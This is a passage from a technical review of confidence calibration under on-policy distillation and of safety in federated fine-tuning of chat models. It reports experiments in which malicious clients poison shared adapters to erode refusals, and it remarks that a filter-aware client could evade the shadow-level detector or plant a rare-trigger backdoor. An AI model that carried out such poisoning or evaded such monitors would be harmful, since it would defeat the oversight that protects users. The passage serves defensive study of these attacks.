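| Qwen3, chemistry | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 | −11.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3, tools | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Olmo, tools | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |

The paper's own table contradicts its conclusion that ordinary on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose in every case, but the gap between confidence and accuracy never grew. With SDFT, Qwen3's average confidence in chemistry rose from 0.897 to 0.972 while its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap shrank by more than 10 points. With SDPO, accuracy reached 80.6% and most of the gap closed. The models were badly overconfident before distillation and, in most cases, remained so afterwards.

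The teacher's extra information may not be the main cause either. The team also trained both models by reinforcement learning without such a teacher. In chemistry, ECE was then 16.9% for Qwen3 and 35.3% for Olmo, compared with 15.7% and 28.6% under SDPO. On tool use, the two methods' ECEs were within 3 points of each other for both models.

Tests on a subject other than the one used in training give better evidence for the paper's claim. After Olmo trained on tool use with SDFT, its accuracy in chemistry was 32.9%, about the same as the 33.8% before training, but its confidence had risen from 0.831 to 0.903. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 49 to 57 points. Training on one subject can evidently raise a model's confidence in another without improving its accuracy there, although the gap grew by less than one point in the three other combinations of model and subject.

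Distillation can also make confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, a score that is zero if the model always states the same confidence. On tool use, SDFT lowered Qwen3's score from 0.396 to 0.085. When the team trained the model on chemistry and then on tool use, the score fell to 0.000. A service could not use that model's confidence to decide which questions to pass on. SDPO improved the score in all four cases, so on-policy distillation does not always cause this collapse.

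The tests were also small. The published SDFT percentages are consistent with test sets of about 210 chemistry questions and 68 tool-use tasks, and with 68 tasks the standard error on accuracy is nearly 6 percentage points. All of these calibration results use the confidence that the models stated, so they don't show how the token probabilities changed.

They also don't settle the case of a large teacher and a small student, because these teachers were copies of the student with extra information. Ordinary distillation might cause a similar problem for a different reason. If a teacher that is right 90% of the time states 90% confidence, a student could learn to state the same number while being right only 60% of the time, which gives the 30-point gap in the earlier example. Testing this would require comparing the stated confidence of a large teacher and its student. The Salesforce study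 doesn't make that comparison, and the experiments with larger teachers described above measure the model's probabilities instead.

### Training on measured success rates

CaOPD corrects the confidence level that the student learns to state. For each training question, the student writes eight answers, and a program checks them. If three are right, the success rate is 0.375. The method replaces the stated confidence with this rate, both in the student's answer and in the material shown to the teacher, then trains with the usual loss. The student thus learns confidence from its own results while still learning its reasoning from the teacher.

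The ECE fell in all eight comparisons with the corresponding ordinary method, and accuracy never dropped by more than half a point. For Qwen3 trained with SDFT on tool use, the ECE fell from 32.1% to 22.8%. Its confidence was therefore still off by about 23 points on average, and the gap in the table is only −0.7 points because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel out.

The improvement did not always carry over to other subjects. After training on tool use, Qwen3's ECE in chemistry was much lower with CaOPD (35.8%) than without it (59.9%). After training on chemistry, its ECE on tool use was only slightly lower with CaOPD (30.7%) than without it (32.9%) or before any training (32.4%). A developer should therefore include questions from every subject in which the confidence will matter.

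The extra compute CaOPD needs for training depends on the underlying method. SDPO already generates several answers per question, so CaOPD only has to check them. SDFT generates one, so CaOPD adds eight more per question. Generating fewer saves compute but makes the targets coarser. With a single answer, the target can only be 0 or 1. CaOPD doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished model.

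The method also needs a way to check answers, which is easy for multiple-choice questions and hard for essays. As a substitute, the researchers counted how often the student's answers agreed with one from the better-informed teacher. With this substitute, the ECE for Qwen3 with SDFT was 27.1% in chemistry and 24.0% on tool use, each within about a point of the result when answers were checked for correctness.

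Reinforcement learning can also penalise misplaced confidence, but in this study doing so lowered accuracy. Two such methods brought Qwen3's ECE in chemistry down to 14.3% and 15.1%, close to CaOPD's 14.1% with SDPO. Their accuracy was 65.8% and 61.6%, compared with 74.5% for reinforcement learning without the penalty and 80.3% for CaOPD.

### Calibration under federated training

A limited search found no measurements of calibration in language models trained by federated learning. The nearest evidence concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify images. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025) compared federated fine-tuning with fine-tuning on pooled data. They divided standard image datasets among 100 clients, giving each a different mix of classes, and trained for 50 rounds with 10 clients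 in each round.

Most of the methods tested were forms of prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns a few vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a". With one widely used version, accuracy on a 100-class test fell from 77.9% with training on pooled data to 72.4% with federated training, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.9% to 9.3%. ECE rose in all six comparisons, which covered three versions of prompt tuning on two datasets.

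Part of that increase may come from how the team measured it. In the federated runs, they calculated the ECE separately for each client and then averaged the results, and small samples inflate the ECE. If a model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, its accuracy on a group of ten answers will still differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, by chance. Dividing a test set of 10,000 images among 100 clients would leave each client only 100 images to spread over all the groups. Comparing the pooled and federated models on the same undivided test set would avoid this problem.

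Comparisons among the federated methods are more reliable because all of them had the same clients. Training small modules inside the network gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration than prompt tuning. On the ten-class dataset, one such method reached 96.8% accuracy with an ECE of 3.0%, compared with 92.4% and 4.9% for the basic form of federated prompt tuning. LoRA adapters, which are also common in language models, were among the best options. According to Singha and colleagues, the choice of what to train mattered more than the rule for combining the clients' updates. It is unknown whether this holds for models that generate text.

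Evidence on language models is lacking partly because of the available tests. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, reviewed six federated benchmarks, none of which measured whether confidence matched accuracy. They also argue, without reporting experiments, that averaging can hide a mismatch. For example, a shared model might be 80% confident at both a hospital and a law firm, but right 60% of the time at the hospital and 100% of the time at the law firm. With equal numbers of questions, the combined accuracy is 80% and the combined expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though confidence is 20 points too high at the hospital and 20 points too low at the law firm. The server could detect this only if each client measured and reported its own ECE.

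The nearly equal losses in the DiLoCo experiments don't rule out a change in calibration either. If a token's true probability is 60% and the model gives it 65%, the loss rises by only about 0.005. In the study by Charles and colleagues, at 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 0.025 higher with eight clients than in ordinary training, a gap large enough to include an error of that size. Measuring the expected calibration error of the saved models would take little compute.

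### Other remedies and their costs

**Better teacher probabilities.** A developer who stores teacher probabilities can prevent much of the overconfidence by using the random sampling proposed in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. With only 12 stored tokens, the 3-billion-parameter student had an ECE of 0.2%, the same as with full probabilities. Training the paper's smaller student this way was about 10% slower than ordinary training, not counting the teacher's run.

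Storing the teacher's probabilities accurately doesn't help if the teacher itself is overconfident. Brown and Russell trained a small network to predict the correct answer from the teacher's internal activations, then gave that network's probabilities to the student. This reduced the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy from 21 points to 6 (35.5% confidence, 29.4% accuracy). The method needs labelled questions and access to the teacher's internals, so it doesn't work with a teacher available only through a paid interface.

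Temperature scaling corrects token probabilities after training by dividing the logits by a temperature, T. The developer picks T so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. With two options, 90% confidence corresponds to a logit difference of 2.20 and 60% to 0.41, so the model in the first example would need a T of about 5.4 to lower its confidence from 90% to 60%. Scaling doesn't change accuracy if the model always picks the most likely option.

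Temperature scaling uses almost no compute, but it needs access to the logits and a labelled set that resembles real use. It doesn't change the confidence the model states in words. A single shared temperature cannot correct confidence for both the hospital and the law firm, since one needs lower confidence and the other higher. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, says only that the method may be helpful. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of a fine-tuned Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, but an adapter trained to represent uncertainty about its own weights was better calibrated and more accurate. The adapter samples its weights four times per prediction, which can take up to four times as much computation.

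A developer can also fine-tune a finished chat model specifically for calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) derives a critical accuracy that limits this approach. On one side of it, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. On the other side, perfect calibration is impossible, and the developer may have to give up some accuracy or accept some error in the model's confidence.

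Generating several answers and measuring how well they agree can help estimate a model's confidence without retraining, but the extra computation can cancel out the computation saved by using a small model. Eight answers from a 1-billion-parameter student take about as much arithmetic as one answer of the same length from an 8-billion-parameter model.

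## Keeping a model safe when many clients train it

Clients that train a model on private data may change its refusals as well as its confidence. The risk is clearest in federated fine-tuning, where several organisations adapt a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Clients may weaken those refusals by accident or on purpose, and either is harder to notice because of the privacy that makes federated training attractive.

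### A round of federated fine-tuning

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that writes medical letters. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe three options. The hospitals can pool their letters, which privacy law may forbid. Each can train alone, but the survey cites a result in which models trained alone scored up to 7% lower on the knowledge test MMLU than a federated one. Or they can train together without sharing the letters:

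1. Every client downloads the same chat model, which has already had safety training.
2. The server sends the current adapter to some or all of the clients.
3. Each client trains the adapter on its private data for a number of local steps and leaves the model's original weights alone.
4. The clients send back their adapters.
5. The server combines them into one adapter, and the next round starts from that.

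The usual adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the client runs the model with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8 (B has eight columns and A has eight rows), the client trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

This makes federated training possible over ordinary connections. One adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, from an experiment described below, has 3.41 million parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 6.8 megabytes and the full model 16 gigabytes. At 10 megabits per second, a client could upload the adapter in under 6 seconds and the full model in about three and a half hours. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of devices outside data centres have less than 10 megabits per second of bandwidth.

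### Why averaging adapters is inexact

Servers often average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, but a client's model depends on the product of its B and A. Suppose B and A are single numbers, and two clients end a round with (1, 1) and (3, 3). The clients changed the model by 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging B and A separately gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4.

For m clients with equal weight, the error is

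(1/m) Σ BᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā = (1/m) Σ (Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā)

where B̄ and Ā are the averages. It is zero if the clients agree on either matrix. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, point out that the error can grow when clients take more local steps or have more dissimilar data, and that it compounds over the rounds.

The server could average the products instead, but *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the server cannot then split the average back into one B and one A for the next round. The average of ten rank-8 adapters can have a rank of up to 80. Researchers have proposed several remedies.

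| Remedy | Exact? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix A for the whole run and train only B | Yes | The adapter can learn less |
| Train B and A in alternate rounds | Yes | The two cannot adapt to each other within a round |
| Stack the clients' adapters into one | Yes | Ten adapters of rank 8 become one of rank 80 |
| Average the products and compress the result | No | The server does extra work, and some of the update is lost |
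| Average separately and add the error to the frozen weights | Yes | The base model changes every round |
| Train some columns of B and the opposite rows of A | Yes | Each round trains only part of the adapter |

Compression may lose little of the combined update. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) trained a model for images and text, and its compressed adapters kept an average of 94.6% of the update's singular-value energy, a measure of its size. In the fifth remedy, from *FedEx-LoRA* (2024), the server in the example with single numbers would keep 2 and 2 and add the missing 1 to the frozen weight.

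Ma and colleagues propose the last remedy. In each round, the server randomly picks which columns of B the clients train, and the clients train only the rows of A that pair with the other columns. No client changes both halves of the same pair, so the error disappears. The team reports better results than earlier methods on models including a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

An exact merge can still be unsafe, because it also reproduces any harmful changes exactly. With any of these methods, the merged model differs from every client's model, so safety tests on the clients' models don't cover it.

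### Exchanging predictions instead of adapters

Clients can also cooperate through distillation. *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data* (2025) describes a procedure in which each client trains a model on its private data and runs it on a shared set of public prompts. The clients, acting as teachers, send their predictions to the server, which combines them and trains its own student model to match. The server then returns the combined predictions, and the clients train on them too. *TallyTrain* (2026) traces the version with public prompts to 2019.

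How much traffic clients save by sending predictions instead of weights depends on how many possible outputs the model has. *Who to Trust?* (2025) trained a small classifier that sorts questions into ten classes. Each client sent about 2 megabytes of predictions over the whole run, compared with 172 megabytes for a method that exchanges weights.

In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026), each client predicts one token after each of 2,048 prompts. For each prediction, it sends a compressed value for every one of the tens of thousands of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. This comes to about 103 megabytes per round regardless of the model's size, which is far less than sending all the weights of a large model but 15 times as much as sending the 6.8-megabyte adapter above.

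*Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) proposes sending only the most likely tokens. Sending 100 tokens per prompt at 6 bytes each would reduce the 103 megabytes to 1.2, though keeping too few tokens can make the student overconfident.

The main advantage over adapters is that a large hospital and a small clinic can use models of different sizes and designs, because the server needs only the models' outputs. Adapters can be averaged directly only if they fit the same base model.

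Predictions can still reveal private information. If one hospital's model is unusually accurate on prompts about a rare disease, the server can guess that the hospital treats patients who have it. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) is about leaks of this kind. Choosing better prompts can also mean giving the server more information about patients. *Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) warns that prompts unlike the clients' data make distillation less useful, and suggests that clients send statistics about their data so that the server can choose closer ones.

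If the shared prompts include harmful requests, the server can check which clients' models have begun to answer them, without access to any client's weights or data. This check works best for accidental damage to a model's safety, because a dishonest client could send false predictions.

### When harmless data wear down refusals

Earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning on harmless chats or school mathematics can weaken a model's refusals, so a client can make the shared model less safe without doing anything wrong. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect after training on code and on sentiment classification.

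Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rose from 0% to more than 52%, even with examples chosen because they should have disturbed refusals least. A filter for toxic text would not have helped, since *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that damage safety pass through such filters.

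These experiments trained one model in one place. Averaging the clients' updates may reduce the damage if each client's data push the model in a different direction. But if every client trains the model to answer directly and none trains it to refuse, their updates probably all weaken refusals, and averaging preserves that shared effect.

In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate case in which well-meaning clients have toxic material, such as old chat logs, in their data. Ten simulated clients trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on pairs of better and worse answers. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and for those the harmful answer was marked as better. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 10.8% to 30.8%.

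To run their remedy on the client, the researchers distilled Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, into one with 25 million that fits on a phone. When the small classifier flags a prompt, the client replaces the preferred answer with a refusal and uses the original answer as the one to avoid. With this method, 14.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25.6% when clients only deleted the flagged examples, so most of the benefit came from training on refusals.

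The repaired model fully answered 94.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 92.8% for the original, so the repair did not make it noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. It was still easy to manipulate. Attacks that automatically search for a successful wording worked 61% of the time, down from 67% for the original. The filter also leaves harmless examples unchanged, so it does not prevent the damage that training on them causes.

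Clients can add a few safety examples to their own data. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each client trained Llama 2 on 500 instructions, including 15 safety examples (3%). The researchers chose that share to cover diverse risks without making the model refuse too much. Without safety training, the shared model's safety score was 38.5, which they describe as high harmfulness. The clients started from the pre-trained version of Llama 2, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same 15 examples would preserve refusals a chat model already has.

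### When some clients send harmful updates

A client can also deliberately train on harmful answers. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had three of ten clients do this while the others trained Llama 2 on ordinary conversations. A judge model rated 26% of the answers to harmful requests as safe, down from 66%. Six older defences left that share between 24% and 28%.

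Those defences look for updates that differ from the rest. Ye and colleagues explain that harmful clients don't stand out because, like honest clients, they train the model to answer directly and in detail. One defence gave two honest clients no weight.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a different kind of filter. Ten clients had 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each took 10 local steps. If two of the ten clients are harmful, at least one takes part in 53% of rounds, and harmful clients then supply at least a third of the average.

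The filter is a linear classifier, trained before the federated run on labelled updates from simulated clients. Its input is the change in the adapter's B matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to a fixed length so that only the direction counts. It returns a probability that the update is harmful. The server uses these probabilities to give suspicious clients less weight, and skips a round if nearly all the clients in it look suspicious. The researchers tried three versions:

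- **Step-level** checks the update after every local step and keeps a running record for each client.
- **Client-level** checks only the final update of each round and averages the results over rounds.
- **Shadow-level** has each client train a second adapter that never enters the shared model. The filter checks only this one, which drifts less as training goes on.

In the shadow version, a client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of its steps that look harmful. If one step in ten looks harmful, the client keeps 48% of its weight. If half do, it keeps less than 1%.

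The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that the judge rated safe, so higher is better. The ordinary clients trained on conversations from LMSYS-Chat, and the harmful clients trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

| Harmful clients and defence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| 20%, no filter | 20.8 | 66.9 |
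| 30%, no filter | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| 30%, best older defence | 20.6 | 67.1 |
| 30%, step-level filter | 76.4 | 58.5 |
| 30%, client-level filter | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| 30%, shadow-level filter | 77.1 | 96.9 |

Two harmful clients were enough to make about four fifths of Llama's answers unsafe. An ordinary quality test would not have detected this, since Llama's helpfulness score was 2.7 out of 10 without harmful clients and 3.2 with them. The shadow-level filter restored safety completely in this comparison. The other two did well with Llama but were less effective with Qwen than the best older defence.

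The difference is partly due to how accurately the filters spot harmful updates. For Llama, all three versions caught at least 97% of harmful updates, but the step-level and client-level filters also flagged between 2.5% and 18% of harmless ones. The shadow-level filter flagged less than 1% of harmless updates, but it did not remove every effect of an attack. When half the clients were harmful and the rest trained on WildChat, another set of conversations, 42% of Llama's answers were safe, compared with 54% without harmful clients.

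I would treat the near-perfect detection with caution. The classifier learned from different examples in the same datasets that supplied the test clients. It may partly have learned to recognise those datasets, so a fair test would use harmful data from a new source. The researchers also didn't test a client that knows about the filter and tries to avoid it. The shadow version seems particularly vulnerable to such a client, because the client trains the adapter that the filter checks.

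The filter also requires all clients to start from the same random adapter weights as the simulated clients, and each base model needs its own classifier. The shadow version raised memory use from 21 to 41 gigabytes, more than many clients have, though training took only 3% longer.

### Privacy against inspection

Every filter of this kind needs each client's update, and an update can reveal something about the text behind it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server and reveals only their sum. (Tao and colleagues also call their weighted average "secure", but it hides nothing from the server.)

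Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 10. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for the first and second clients, 25 for the first and third, and 60 for the second and third, the clients send

- 2 + 40 + 25 = 67
- 3 − 40 + 60 = 23
- 10 − 25 − 60 = −75

The secret numbers cancel in the sum, which is 15. The server can calculate the correct average of 5 but cannot tell that the third client's update was much larger than the others, so a safety filter run by the server would have nothing useful to check. Several compromises are possible.

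FedDetox filters private text on the client's device, so the text never leaves it and the filter is compatible with secure aggregation. But the method relies on clients to run the filter, and a harmful client won't.

A client could run the server's filter on its own update and attach a cryptographic proof that the update passed. This is plausible if the filter is as simple as a linear classifier. The proof would add computation, and it would not stop a harmful update that the filter misses.

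The server could receive one summed update for every five clients and reject groups whose sums look suspicious. A harmful client would be harder to detect among four honest ones, and rejecting its group would discard the honest clients' updates too. Smaller groups would make detection easier but give each client less privacy.

**Trusted hardware.** A protected part of a chip could inspect the updates and release only the filtered average. The clients would then have to trust the chip's maker and the code that runs on it.

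To repair the merged model, Ye and colleagues had the server fine-tune the final adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. The server does not need access to individual updates to do this. When another language model wrote the examples, the share of safe answers rose from 26% to 84%, higher than the share without an attack, and helpfulness held steady. When the damaged model wrote them itself, the share rose to 73% but helpfulness fell.

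Repair has the best evidence of the five for a server that must not inspect updates, and it should also help when harmless data caused the damage. However, it fixes only the problems that the server's operator thinks to cover in the repair examples. If a client trained the model to misbehave only on a rare trigger, 1,000 general examples might not remove that behavior.

### Whether federated pre-training changes safety

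A limited search found no direct safety comparison between models pre-trained with methods such as DiLoCo and conventionally pre-trained models. The published comparisons cover loss and general benchmarks. Pre-trained models rarely refuse requests before safety training, so a useful test would give both models the same safety training, measure how often attacks succeed against them, and measure again after light fine-tuning.

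If all clients train on portions of the same screened text, a large difference seems unlikely. Private text is riskier. The developers of SafeLM, the teacher in Shang and colleagues' experiments, made pre-training safer by rewriting unsafe documents, which requires reading them. In a federated run on private text, each client would have to rewrite its own unsafe documents, and the organiser could not check the result.

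Open networks check contributions mainly to ensure that participants do useful work. Covenant-72B's validator, for example, tested how each update affected the model's predictions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a design in which anyone can join without approval and other participants verify cryptographic proofs of the work. Such checks can catch a participant who does nothing or makes the model worse overall. They are weak evidence of safety, because an update can improve the tested predictions and still change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

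Someone also has to do safety training after the clients have trained the model. INTELLECT-1's organisers fine-tuned the finished model, which gave them the chance to add it. A network without a central organiser would have nobody responsible for this, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that it might also have no off-switch. The paper adds that no training network had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. When a network publishes the model's weights, any user can add safety training or undo it.

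### Checks for each round and for release

During training, the operator of the server should do the following in every round, or every few rounds if testing takes too long.

1. **Test the merged model before sending it out.** Use a fixed set of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and include subjects that the clients work on.
2. **Compare it with the original model as well as with the previous round.** A rise of half a point in attack success looks like chance, but over 100 rounds it adds up to 50 points.
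3. **Set a limit in advance and keep earlier adapters.** If attack success exceeds the limit, go back to the last good adapter and find the cause before continuing.
4. **Limit each client's share of the average.** This matters most under secure aggregation, when the operator cannot single out a harmful update.
5. **Review the clients that a filter rejects.** Some will be honest clients with unusual data, which may be the data the federation most needs.

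Before release, the final model needs broader tests.

1. **Run the full refusal tests** described earlier for distilled students on both the merged model and the original.
2. **Repair and test again.** If the server adds safety training at the end, the clients should check on their own private data that the model still does its job.
3. **Test the version each client will use.** In some designs, clients keep one of the two adapter matrices to themselves, so the server never has the complete model and each client must run the safety tests locally.
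4. **Keep a record of who took part in each round.** Secure aggregation hides what clients send but need not hide who they are. If a problem appears later, the operator can return to an adapter from before a suspect client joined.
5. **Name an organisation that can withdraw the adapter,** and make sure every client knows how to replace it.
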